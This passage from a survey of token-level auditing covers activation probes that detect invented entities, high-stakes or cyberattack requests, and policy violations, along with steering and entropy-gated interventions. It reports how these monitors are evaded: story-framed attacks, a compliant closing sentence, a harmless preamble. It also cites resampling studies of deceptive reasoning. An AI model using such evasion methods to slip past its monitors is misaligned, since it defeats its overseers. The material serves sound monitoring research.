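| HealthBench, Llama 8B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, Llama 70B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 70B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Obeso and colleagues scored each entity by its highest-scoring token, both for the probe and for entropy. The probe's advantage in long texts therefore comes from what it reads at those tokens and from its training on about 25,000 labelled samples, not from a better choice of tokens. On short answers from the smaller model, entropy, which needs no training, did slightly better than the linear probe. Adding small trainable adapters to the language model raised the LongFact results to 0.89 and 0.90.

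These AUROCs apply only when the entities have already been marked. A deployed monitor would have to score every token, and false alarms on ordinary words would add to those on genuine names. Even among marked entities, the linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model caught only 65 per cent of the invented ones at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the genuine ones. At those rates, in a text with 100 entities, 15 of them invented, it would flag about ten invented entities and eight or nine genuine ones.

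On short answers, probes trained on long texts came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short answers. Probes trained on short answers trailed by about 0.10 when tested on long texts, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. An auditor of long reports should therefore not rely on a probe trained only on trivia questions.

Probes also worked on text written by a different model. When a probe read one model's hidden states as that model processed another model's text, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the first model's own text. This makes probes useful for auditing a commercial model whose hidden states are unavailable. It also suggests that much of the signal comes from information about the subject encoded in the probed model, not from peculiarities of the model that wrote the text. Probes on larger models did better, which is consistent with this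 explanation.

The method cannot easily flag a false statement that combines real entities, such as one that credits a real scientist with someone else's discovery, because no single name in the statement is invented.

### Properties spread over a conversation

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, including ordinary requests for medical or financial advice. They trained the probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels high-stakes conversations.

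They compared the five pooling rules above and a softmax rule, which gives more weight to tokens with higher probe scores. Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with only small differences between them, while the last token did consistently poorly. The maximum and the rolling means nearly matched the best rules on one medical dataset but not elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes usually requires the whole conversation, but that a few specific words may be enough in the medical dataset.

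A probe with learned attention can give the most weight to misleading tokens. In one example, the word "jammer" indicated high stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes. Placing a harmful request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona also lowered the score. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe detected 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model used as a monitor detected 55 per cent.

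Learned weights also need enough training data. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean was the strongest rule when they had few examples. This may help explain a contrary result in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), where attention did worse than the mean.

Bakker and Louizos wanted to move a probe from one model to another without new labels. They described each hidden state by its angles to the hidden states of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Different models can process the same anchors, so the descriptions have the same format even if the models' hidden states differ in length. For safety monitoring, they used 600 training prompts and averaged over all the tokens in each response.

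Replacing this average with learned attention lowered the AUROC, both on the original model and after transfer. Giving the rarer unsafe examples more weight in training helped, but attention still did worse overall, particularly on long responses in one of the two datasets. But with ordinary hidden states, attention and averaging performed about equally well. The result is therefore a reason for caution about combining attention with this way of describing hidden states, but only weak evidence against attention in general.

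### Very long inputs

Dilution is much worse in texts with hundreds of thousands of tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the model's response. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini services.

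Training probes on long inputs cost 22 times as much, so the researchers trained most of them on short inputs. They then tested the probes on attack requests hidden among large amounts of computer code, and on harmless inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
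| Maximum for each of several learned scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The mean missed 13.7 per cent of short attacks and ordinary attention missed 10.0 per cent, so testing only short inputs would have hidden most of the problem.

The attention formula shows how this can happen. Suppose q · hₜ is 5 for one suspicious token and 0 for all the others. The suspicious token then gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other token. That is 43 per cent of the total weight in a text of 200 tokens, but less than 0.02 per cent in one of 900,000. A probe trained on long inputs can learn larger differences in weight, which probably explains why it missed so few attacks.

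Rolling attention avoids this by calculating the weights separately within each window of ten tokens and then taking the highest window score. The 899,990 tokens outside a window can't reduce the weight of a suspicious token inside it. They can still cause false alarms, because each window is another chance for a high score.

The plain maximum is more vulnerable to such false alarms. In the earlier example, noise alone reached about 2.75 in 200 tokens. In 900,000 tokens it would reach about 4.8, almost as high as the signal of 5. A threshold of 4 would wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100 of the short texts but practically all of the long ones.

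Kramár and colleagues chose rolling attention for their further experiments. Their overall error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which suits a service where almost all users are harmless. An auditor who can accept reading some harmless texts might prefer the maximum, which missed only 0.4 per cent of the long attacks.

Better pooling did not make the probes secure against deliberate evasion. When another model disguised the attack requests as part of a story, rolling attention missed 42 per cent of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent when asked to classify the same inputs.

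### When the last token works best

In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can draw on the entire text. This is an advantage when the property the probe is meant to detect depends on how the parts of the text fit together and the model has combined them by that token.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found such an advantage with descriptions of cases that follow or break a regulation. Their detector takes the difference between the average hidden states of compliant and violating cases, and scores a new case by how far its hidden state lies in that direction. These are its average AUROCs over 20 areas of regulation:

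| Tokens read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over the response | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

Excluding the tokens before the response from the mean removed most of its disadvantage. *Grounding Probes* (2026) gives a reason to exclude them when checking answers against a source. The source passage and question are the same for faithful and unfaithful answers, so their tokens cannot distinguish the two. In a left-to-right model, the hidden states at those tokens are also identical.

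The high score for the last token is less impressive because a simple model that counts words reached 0.896 on the same cases, higher than the detector scored using the maximum or the mean over all tokens. The detector also performed just as well after Sadhu and colleagues deleted the regulation or replaced it with an unrelated one. It seems to detect descriptions of wrongdoing in general, without comparing them with the regulation.

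It also depended heavily on the final words. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence at the end reversed the verdict on 72 per cent of the violations it had caught, so whoever writes the last sentence can largely control the verdict. An opposing sentence at the beginning had almost no effect. When the text ended with the regulation instead of the facts of the case, the AUROC fell to 0.668.

A last-token probe seems to tolerate irrelevant text better than text written to sound compliant. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the last token was also the best position for recognising harmful prompts, ahead of the mean and the first token in three models. Adding 200 harmless tokens lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 86.3 to 81.5 in one model.

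Some comparisons favour the last token by design. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the maximum probe score across tokens did worse than reading the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. But the researchers had fitted the probe's direction at the last token before applying it to every token. They note that this does not show how a probe fitted on all tokens would have done.

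The last token is also awkward to use for monitoring text as the model writes it, because it changes at every step. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked probe scores along reasoning traces and found that the mean and maximum were stable but the last-token score was not. A brief rise in the last-token score may reflect the current word more than any change in the model's reasoning.

### Matching the tokens to the property

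Most of these results can be explained by where the evidence lies in the text. An invented date takes up only a few tokens, so a probe should read those tokens or take the maximum score across the text. Evidence about the stakes of a conversation is often spread over many sentences, which favours the mean or attention. Whether a case describes a violation may be clearest at the end, after the model has read all the facts. A rule that works on a paragraph may still fail on a text of a million tokens.

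The best rule can differ even between similar tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* tested probes for environmental, social and governance topics. The last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance content. A suggested explanation is that environmental content was easy enough to recognise from the last token alone, while the harder topics depended on a few strong signals. Auditors would benefit from comparing several rules on labelled texts similar in kind and length to those they will audit.

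A probe can also learn which tokens to read when its training labels apply to whole texts and don't mark where the errors are. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) describes a detector called HaMI that selects the few tokens with the highest hallucination scores in each response. Training raises these scores in incorrect responses and lowers them in correct ones. According to *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), HaMI also weights the tokens by uncertainty, whereas the later paper's method uses only hidden states.

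None of these studies selects tokens by the computation they need, whether measured by settling depth or by sufficient compute. HaMI comes closest, but it uses uncertainty as its measure of difficulty. By contrast, Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, train on Obeso and colleagues' data but ignore the labels of passages that contain a token with very high surprisal, because they regard these passages as noisy.

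A direct test would run the same probe on equal numbers of tokens chosen by settling depth, by entropy and at random. Settling depth might do well on calculations, where the result settles late and contains the answer. It might do worse on names. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a long name takes the most depth, whereas Orgad and colleagues' probes worked best at the last token of the answer.

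## Intervening at selected tokens

A probe can flag a mistake as a model makes it, but it does not change the text. Researchers have also tried to correct models as they write, often by intervening only at selected tokens. Most of these methods select tokens by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Others use the distance between a hidden state and the desired behaviour, or the effect of an image on the next token. None of the methods below selects tokens by the computation they need. The interventions also give some evidence about influence.

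A selective method may work because it intervenes at the right tokens, or only because it intervenes often enough. Comparing it with intervention at an equal number of random tokens would distinguish between these explanations, but few studies do this.

### Steering, gates and other interventions

The usual form of steering adds a vector to the model's activations. Researchers typically get the vector by comparing hidden states from texts that show a behaviour with those from texts that don't. A gate is a rule that decides at which tokens to add it. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, write this as

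h̃ₜ = hₜ + mₜ · α · v

where hₜ is the hidden state at one layer, v is the steering vector with its length set to 1, and α is the strength. The gate mₜ is 1 at tokens that receive the vector and 0 elsewhere. Ordinary steering sets it to 1 at every token.

Adding a vector leaves the choice of token to the model, whereas replacing a token overrides that choice. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes an intermediate method. At gated positions, it multiplies each token's probability by e^(βV), where V estimates how good the finished text will be if the model writes that token, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the model gives "delete" a probability of 0.6 and "archive" 0.4, and V is 0 for "delete" and 1 for "archive". If β is 1, the probability of "archive" rises to 0.64 after normalization.

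A system can also pause at a token and do extra computation before continuing. This computation may produce a steering vector, so pausing and steering can overlap.

Steering has side effects partly because a model represents many concepts in a limited space. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that the directions for different concepts must therefore overlap, so pushing a hidden state towards one concept also moves it along others. In their theory, one can estimate the size of this unintended push for a given input, but not predict whether it will help or hinder the intended change. This would explain why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others, and it is a reason to steer as few tokens as possible.

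### Steering random tokens

The simplest gate is a coin toss. Eshraghi and colleagues steered each token with a fixed probability, whatever the text said. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B less toxic, or to make them express fear or sadness, and had classifiers score continuations of up to 128 tokens. These are the results for Gemma, as changes in the average probability that the classifier assigned:

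| Share of tokens steered | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering a random half of the tokens achieved 90 per cent of the toxicity reduction from steering 87 per cent of them, but produced less than half as much fear. In Llama, steering a random half achieved more than 95 per cent of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. Keeping most of the effect while steering half the tokens therefore does not show that a method's choice of tokens matters. Eshraghi and colleagues recommend random selection as a control for any selective method.

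Steering fewer tokens also harmed fluency less. In Gemma, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model) and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered. But Eshraghi and colleagues kept the steering strength fixed, so steering fewer tokens also meant steering less overall. They describe steering more tokens and steering more strongly as interchangeable ways to get the same change in behaviour. Weaker steering at every token might therefore have preserved fluency just as well.

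Fluency scores also don't detect changes of subject. The unsteered model continued the opening "Keep in mind this" with a programming tutorial. With half its tokens steered towards fear, it produced text about catching Covid and being scared of dying.

Another version steered only the first 32 or 64 tokens, in a random share of the texts. The other texts received no steering, which lowered the average effect. With a 32-token window and half the texts steered, fear rose by 0.050 on average, which implies a rise of about 0.10 in the steered texts, where about 27 per cent of tokens were steered. Steering 29 per cent of tokens at random raised fear by 0.055. For toxicity, the same calculation gives a rise of 0.21 for the opening window and 0.19 for random tokens, so position made little difference. Perhaps the opening matters more for fear because it sets the subject of the text.

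### Choosing tokens by their distance from the target

In a follow-up, *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compared random and deliberate token selection. Every gate had the same budget, meaning the share of tokens it could steer, and used the same vector at the same strength, so only the choice of tokens differed.

One of their gates steers the tokens whose hidden states are least aligned with the desired behaviour, as measured along the steering vector. It looks at one token at a time, so it treats a brief lapse and a long drift alike. A second gate adds a memory:

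pₜ = p₀ + κ₁eₜ + κ₂ēₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of steering token t, eₜ is how far the token falls short of the target, and ēₜ is a running average of recent shortfalls. Suppose p₀ is 0.2, κ₁ is 0.1, κ₂ is 0.3, and the average gives each new token a weight of 0.1. The first token with a shortfall of 1 then has a 0.33 chance of being steered. If the shortfall stays at 1, the tenth token in a row has a chance of about 0.50.

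In tests on two models, these two gates changed behaviour more than the other gates with the same budget, including random selection and selection by entropy. Their advantage was largest when the budget was small, and they also preserved fluency best.

For general behaviour such as tone or toxicity, intervening at well-chosen tokens works better than intervening at the same number of random ones. The tokens should be chosen by their distance from the target behaviour rather than by the model's uncertainty, because a model can give similar probabilities to two equally polite words or a high probability to an insult. When it is possible to intervene at half the tokens, random selection may be good enough for a task like reducing toxicity.

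### Replacing tokens where entropy is high

The case for entropy is stronger in mathematical reasoning. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. Each base model answered the MATH-500 problems, always writing its most probable token, and the researchers recorded which token the trained model would have preferred at each position. The two disagreed at only about 1 to 4 per cent of tokens. At these positions, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five, and average entropy was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

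When the researchers used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed, the base model became exactly as accurate as the trained one. This is not very surprising, because both models always write their top token, so the corrected text is essentially what the trained model would have written by itself. The small number of tokens that had to change is more informative.

The more useful experiment used the base model's entropy, rather than the disagreements, to decide where to intervene. It substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever that entropy exceeded 1.2, which affected 1.2 to 8.3 per cent of tokens. The accuracies below come from the same work's main benchmark results on MATH-500.

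| Base model and training method | Accuracy before → after training | Result of entropy-gated replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 58.6 → 65.6% | Matched the trained model |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 58.6 → 73.2% | Came close |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 29.8 → 49.6% | Improved on the base model, but did not match |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 51.4 → 74.6% | Improved on the base model, but did not match |

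The gate worked best where training had made the least difference. It matched the full correction where that difference was 7 points, came close at 15, and fell short at 20 and 23. With only four pairs, this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense because the more training has changed a model, the more likely some important changes are to occur at tokens below the entropy threshold, and one missed correction can spoil a solution.

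As a control, Akgül and colleagues put random tokens at the positions where the models disagreed, and accuracy was no better than the base model's. This shows that the replacement tokens have to be good ones, but it doesn't test whether the choice of positions matters. Testing that would require putting the trained model's tokens at random positions.

In that test, chosen positions would almost certainly do better than random ones, but mainly because reinforcement learning changes little where a model is nearly certain. Suppose the models disagree at 20 tokens in a solution of 1,000. Replacing 50 random tokens would change only one on average, because both models would write the same token at the other 49. An entropy gate that selects 50 tokens could include most of the 20. If both models make the same confident mistake, replacing tokens would not correct it.

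This intervention also needs a trained model to supply the better tokens. Akgül and colleagues therefore used the entropy gate to train base models on their own correct and incorrect solutions to 50 problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B then solved 50.2 per cent of MATH-500, slightly more than the version trained with GRPO, for about $4 instead of $200. They varied the entropy threshold but did not try the same training on randomly chosen tokens.

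### Pausing at uncertain tokens

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time*, need no second model. Their method, SRGen, pauses when the entropy of the next token is unusually high for the surrounding text:

Hₜ > mean + 4 × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the previous 25 tokens. If they are 0.2 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.6, so a token with an entropy of 0.5 passes. In a more predictable stretch with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the threshold is 0.14, and the same entropy triggers a pause.

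During the pause, SRGen computes a correction to the last hidden state before the model converts it to probabilities. It starts with a vector of zeros and takes three small steps to reduce

(1 − λ) × (surprisal of the text so far) + λ × (entropy of the next token)

The first term keeps the correction consistent with what the model has already written, and the second makes the next choice more decisive. The weight λ is small, and 0.05 works well. The model uses the corrected state for one token and then discards the vector. Despite the method's name, the model writes no reflection and receives no new information about the problem.

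In one example, the question gives the sum of the first N positive odd numbers as 121 and asks for N. The original model began restating the question as "The sum of the first N positive even numbers" and answered 10. With SRGen, the model wrote "odd" at that point and correctly answered 11.

The table shows percentage accuracy without and with SRGen, averaged over five runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Science (GPQA) | Programming (EvalPlus) |
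|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.6 → 22.0 | 6.0 → 9.3 | 31.8 → 33.8 | 45.7 → 47.6 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 49.3 → 61.3 | 35.3 → 42.7 | 50.0 → 51.3 | 73.1 → 73.7 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 48.0 → 53.3 | 30.7 → 36.0 | 46.4 → 48.5 | 71.3 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 → 82.7 | 70.7 → 76.0 | 63.5 → 65.7 | 87.1 → 87.8 |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so Qwen3-32B's 6-point gain on the 2024 exam amounts to nine more correct answers out of 150. But accuracy rose for every model on all six benchmarks tested, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

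SRGen added modest overhead. On 100 MATH-500 problems, it increased running time from 1,025 to 1,198 seconds, generated tokens by about 11 per cent, and peak memory from 15.7 to 17.8 gigabytes. Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites a finished draft, took 2,316 seconds and usually improved accuracy less than SRGen did.

SRGen seems to make a model more reliable without extending what it can solve. As Mu and colleagues allowed more attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once converged with that of the original model. SRGen also deliberately lowers entropy at the tokens where the model was least certain, so an auditor would have to record the entropy before the correction or lose that sign of uncertainty.

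Mu and colleagues did not report applying the same correction at random positions. The nearest comparison is with SLOT, an earlier method that computes one vector from the prompt and uses it throughout the answer. On MATH-500, SRGen was more accurate than SLOT in all four models tested, by 0.4 to 5.2 percentage points. However, SRGen also computes a new vector at each pause, so its higher accuracy may not come from its choice of tokens.

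### Steering whole reasoning steps

Another method uses entropy to determine both where to steer and how strongly. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) steer every token in a reasoning step if the entropy of its first token is in the top 20 per cent. The steering strength is that entropy's percentile, so the 90th percentile gives a strength of 0.9.

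The steering vectors come from a run on 200 problems in which the model generated 32 alternative next steps at each uncertain transition. A second language model judged whether each alternative made progress. The vectors point from the average unproductive step towards productive ones, and the system groups them by the hidden state that preceded the steps. When the model later reaches an uncertain transition, the system finds the group with the most similar hidden state and picks one of its vectors at random.

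This intervention raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks from 70.6 to 74.6 per cent. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts rose from 78.6 to 84.4 per cent. Users benefit from the second improvement only if they can tell which of the four answers is correct. Preparing the vectors takes considerable computation, but is done only once for each model.

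Scaling the strength by entropy probably contributes little, because the gate admits only the top fifth of transitions and the strength therefore always lies between 0.8 and 1. The direction of the intervention seems to matter more than its timing. In tests that removed one component at a time, performance fell most when the system no longer matched vectors to the current hidden state, and fell less when the entropy gate was removed.

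There is reasonable evidence that intervening at uncertain tokens can correct some reasoning errors with little extra computation. The evidence that these are the best tokens to choose is weaker. The replacement experiment indirectly supports choosing them, but neither SRGen nor this method has been compared with the same intervention at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

### Reducing false statements about images

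Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that are not there. To reduce these errors, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, steer most strongly at the tokens that depend most on the image. At each step, they run the model with and without the image and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions. A large divergence means that the image strongly influences the next token. This is different from uncertainty, because the model may be very sure of the word "dog" when the image shows one.

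They tested two models on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions. The table compares steering every token equally with varying the strength according to how much the image influences each token. "False" is the percentage of descriptions with at least one invented element, and "coverage" is the percentage of the image's annotated objects that the descriptions mention.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B, false | LLaVA-1.5-7B, coverage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, coverage |
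|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36.4 | 50.3 | 29.0 | 51.6 |
| Fixed strength | 28.1 | 44.5 | 20.0 | 48.9 |
| Adapted strength | 19.7 | 51.8 | 16.7 | 51.2 |

Fixed steering reduced false descriptions partly by lowering coverage, since a model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to invent one. Adapting the strength at each token reduced false descriptions further and recovered the lost coverage. Changing only the overall amount of steering would be unlikely to produce both improvements, because weaker steering should restore coverage but allow more false statements. This is fairly good evidence that the distribution of steering across tokens matters. A stricter test would randomly shuffle the same strengths among the tokens.

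Running the model twice per token increased the time for a description from 3.3 to 6.8 seconds. The method also requires an image to remove. A similar comparison might work for answers based on a source document, but a model answering from memory has no such input, so these results provide little evidence about invented names in a biography.

### Steering before the outcome is settled

Even a well-chosen intervention may fail if it comes too late. Zur and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.2 3B, using as a steering vector the difference in hidden states between 500 solutions that reached a chosen answer and 500 that did not. They started steering at different points in a finished solution and generated ten continuations from each point. They measured success as the share of continuations that reached the chosen answer, minus the share expected without steering.

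In Zur and colleagues' profit-or-loss example, steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", after which success fell abruptly to almost zero. Across positions, the success of steering correlated with the answer's probability before steering (0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale). They conclude that steering works best while the model is still undecided.

Starting earlier also meant steering more tokens, because they added the vector at every token from the starting point onwards. This could explain a gradual decline, but not a sudden drop at one word. The more serious limitation is that the study covered only one small model and four problems. With ten continuations per position, each success rate also has a standard error of up to 0.16. The correlation concerns the probability of one particular answer. It suggests that steering can strengthen an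 alternative answer that the model still has some chance of giving, but it does not show that steering works wherever entropy is high.

Orgad and colleagues' probes detected errors best at the last token of the answer, when the model had already written it. If this holds more widely, errors may be easiest to detect when it is too late to steer away from them. The commitment boundary may also be too late, because the model's confidence in its answer has already jumped by then. A system that detects an error at either point would probably have to return to an earlier token and generate the text again. Eshraghi and colleagues mention one method, FASB, that does this when the model's internal states indicate a need for steering. Going back takes extra computation, but it lets the system use evidence that was not available when the model made its choice.

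## Choosing which tokens to audit, and what that choice misses

Entropy, settling depth, sufficient compute and resampling often select different tokens, so an auditor cannot simply use whichever marker is easiest to compute. Some faults are missed by all four.

### How far the markers agree

Yeom and colleagues tested whether the highest entropy marks the commitment step, the token at which a model begins to state its answer. In 500 full-sentence answers by Qwen3.5-9B, the token with the highest entropy was the commitment step in 20 per cent of cases and was within one token of it in 32 per cent. This is only somewhat better than a random guess, which in a sentence of 15 tokens would hit the commitment step about 7 per cent of the time and land within one token of it about 20 per cent of the time.

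Entropy peaks sharply at the commitment step when averaged over all 500 answers. The answers are aligned at that step, but their other uncertain tokens fall at different positions, so averaging smooths out those peaks. An auditor reading a single answer still has to sort through those tokens.

Entropy is also an imprecise way to find planning tokens. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* defines these as tokens in phrases such as "let's try a different approach", which recur across many solutions. Most of them were among the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, but they made up fewer than 10 per cent of that group. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens has 45 planning tokens, 27 of them in the high-entropy group. An auditor who read all 300 tokens in that group would find those 27 and miss the other 18. The true share of planning tokens in the group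 may be somewhat higher, because the list of phrases is not exhaustive.

Measures of computation agree only moderately, even when defined in the same way. Du and colleagues found correlations between different model families' word rankings of 0.32 to 0.40 on text written by a Qwen model and 0.42 to 0.48 on text written by a Llama model. If two rankings followed a bivariate normal distribution, correlations of 0.32 to 0.48 would mean that their top tenths shared 23 to 31 per cent of their words, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The real overlap may differ because most words tie at the smallest model.

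Unusual wording does not seem to explain this agreement. When Du and colleagues kept only words in which every token had a probability of at least 0.5, the correlation between Qwen and OLMo fell only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.29 on the Qwen text and from 0.42 to 0.40 on the Llama text. Agreement with the layers used by FlexiDepth, the layer-skipping system, was weaker, at about 0.21 across all tasks. An auditor who switched from one measure of computation to another would therefore read a largely different set of words.

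Measures with similar names can capture different properties. *Attention entropy* describes how widely a model's attention is spread over earlier tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.19 between attention entropy and ordinary next-token entropy over 97,995 tokens.

Entropy and influence are more strongly related on average. *EP-GRPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, reports an experiment that replaced 5 per cent of the tokens in each solution with random alternatives. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy ones. One suggested explanation is that models can often use the surrounding text to repair a random error in a predictable passage. The experiment is better evidence about forks than about confident mistakes, because a random replacement usually looks out of place, whereas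 a wrong number that the model considered near-certain may fit its surroundings.

Individual high-entropy tokens may still have no influence. Pang and colleagues give an example in which the model was undecided between "company" and "company's". *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) reports a similar result for another marker, the change in a token's probability when the prompt contains extra information about the answer. The largest changes were mostly in replaceable words such as "But", "So" and "Wait". In one condition, 80 of the 100 tokens that most often had large increases were also among the 100 that most often had large decreases. The marker shows that a token is sensitive to the extra information, but not whether it helps or harms the answer.

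### Access, cost and timing

The table compares the main markers for a text of 1,000 tokens. The cost of resampling assumes 30 continuations from every position.

| Marker | Access required | Extra computation | When it works | Property it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of word, such as names and numbers | Text | Almost none | During generation | None directly |
| Entropy | Probabilities | Almost none | During generation | Uncertainty about the next token |
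| Probe | Activations, usually at one layer | Very little after training | During generation | The property in its training labels |
| Settling depth | Activations at every layer | About twice that of writing the text, for an 8-billion-parameter model | During generation | Computation needed |
| Sufficient compute | Several models and the finished text | One reading by each model | Afterwards | Computation needed |
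| Forced answers | Ability to interrupt the reasoning | One short answer per sentence | Either | Uncertainty about the final answer |
| Masking | Probabilities and ability to edit the text | About 500,000 tokens reread | Afterwards | Influence, with the later text fixed |
| Resampling | Ability to continue from any point, and a way to grade outcomes | About 15 million tokens written | Afterwards | Influence |

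Measuring settling depth in Llama-3.1-8B takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass itself. The model has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so converting one hidden state into logits takes 2 × 4,096 × 128,256, or about 1.05 billion, operations. Doing this at the 31 layers before the last takes about 33 billion operations, compared with about 16 billion for the forward pass. Reading only every fourth layer would reduce the extra work to about half a forward pass, but the measured depth would be less precise.

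The cut-off also has to suit the model. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* reports that tokens settled late in most of the six models it examined. A rule that flags every late token could flag most of the text there. An auditor would do better to rank each model's tokens by how late they settle and read a fixed share from the top.

Measuring sufficient compute takes less computation than one might expect, because a model can process a finished text much faster than it can generate one. The fifteen models in Du and colleagues' panel have about 238 billion parameters in total, so one pass over the text by each takes roughly 3.3 times the arithmetic of one pass by the 72-billion-parameter model. Having to run fifteen models is a greater obstacle than the amount of arithmetic.

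Masking is a cheaper test of influence than resampling. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that replaces one token with a blank and compares the model's predicted answer before and after:

I = KL( answer with the token ‖ answer without it )

Masking the token can change the probability of any set of answers by at most √(I/2). If I is 0.02, the chance of a correct answer changes by no more than 0.1.

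However, masking leaves the later text in place. If a model writes "204" and then uses it in the next three steps, masking the first "204" may have little effect because the later steps still depend on it. A low score therefore does not show that the model would have reached the same answer if it had written something else there.

### The cost of resampling

Generating 30 continuations of 500 tokens from each position in a 1,000-token text takes 15 million tokens. Doing so from only 50 preselected positions takes 750,000, which is 95 per cent fewer. The reduction is the same whichever 50 positions the auditor chooses, so it is only worthwhile if the marker used to choose them finds influential tokens.

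Merrill and Srivastava's deception data show how much computation resampling takes in practice. They report 94.1 million continuations and 91.5 billion generated tokens for about 1.46 million sentences, or about 64 continuations and 62,700 tokens per sentence. They say they sampled 50 continuations per sentence, so the totals may include text from other stages of the work. About 24 graphics processors ran for six weeks, or roughly one processor-minute per sentence.

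Even so, they tested only 14 or 15 sentences per trace, out of an average of 43 to 70 depending on the model. They first searched for the point where deception becomes more likely than not, then kept testing sentences inside the interval where that likelihood rises most. At 62,700 tokens per sentence, this took about 915,000 tokens per trace, whereas testing every sentence would take about 3.5 million. The search needs no separate marker, but it can start only when the outcome is known, and it may miss smaller changes elsewhere in the trace.

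Sampling fewer continuations also saves computation. Merrill and Srivastava took 100 short deceptive traces from one model in the card game and compared smaller samples with a reference of 100 continuations per sentence.

| Continuations per sentence | Average error in the deception rate | Large jumps located within one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 74% |
| 25 | 0.058 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.033 | 94% |

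The error with 50 continuations is an underestimate, because those 50 are half of the 100 in the reference. The error relative to the model's true deception rate should be about 1.4 times as large, or 0.047. With ten continuations, an auditor can still find about three quarters of the large jumps, and so could start with ten and add more only where the rate seems to change.

Resampling takes more compute when the unit is a token. Bigelow and colleagues collected 1.77 billion tokens to analyse 100 questions with two models, or nearly 9 million per text, although they resampled one of the models only at sentence boundaries.

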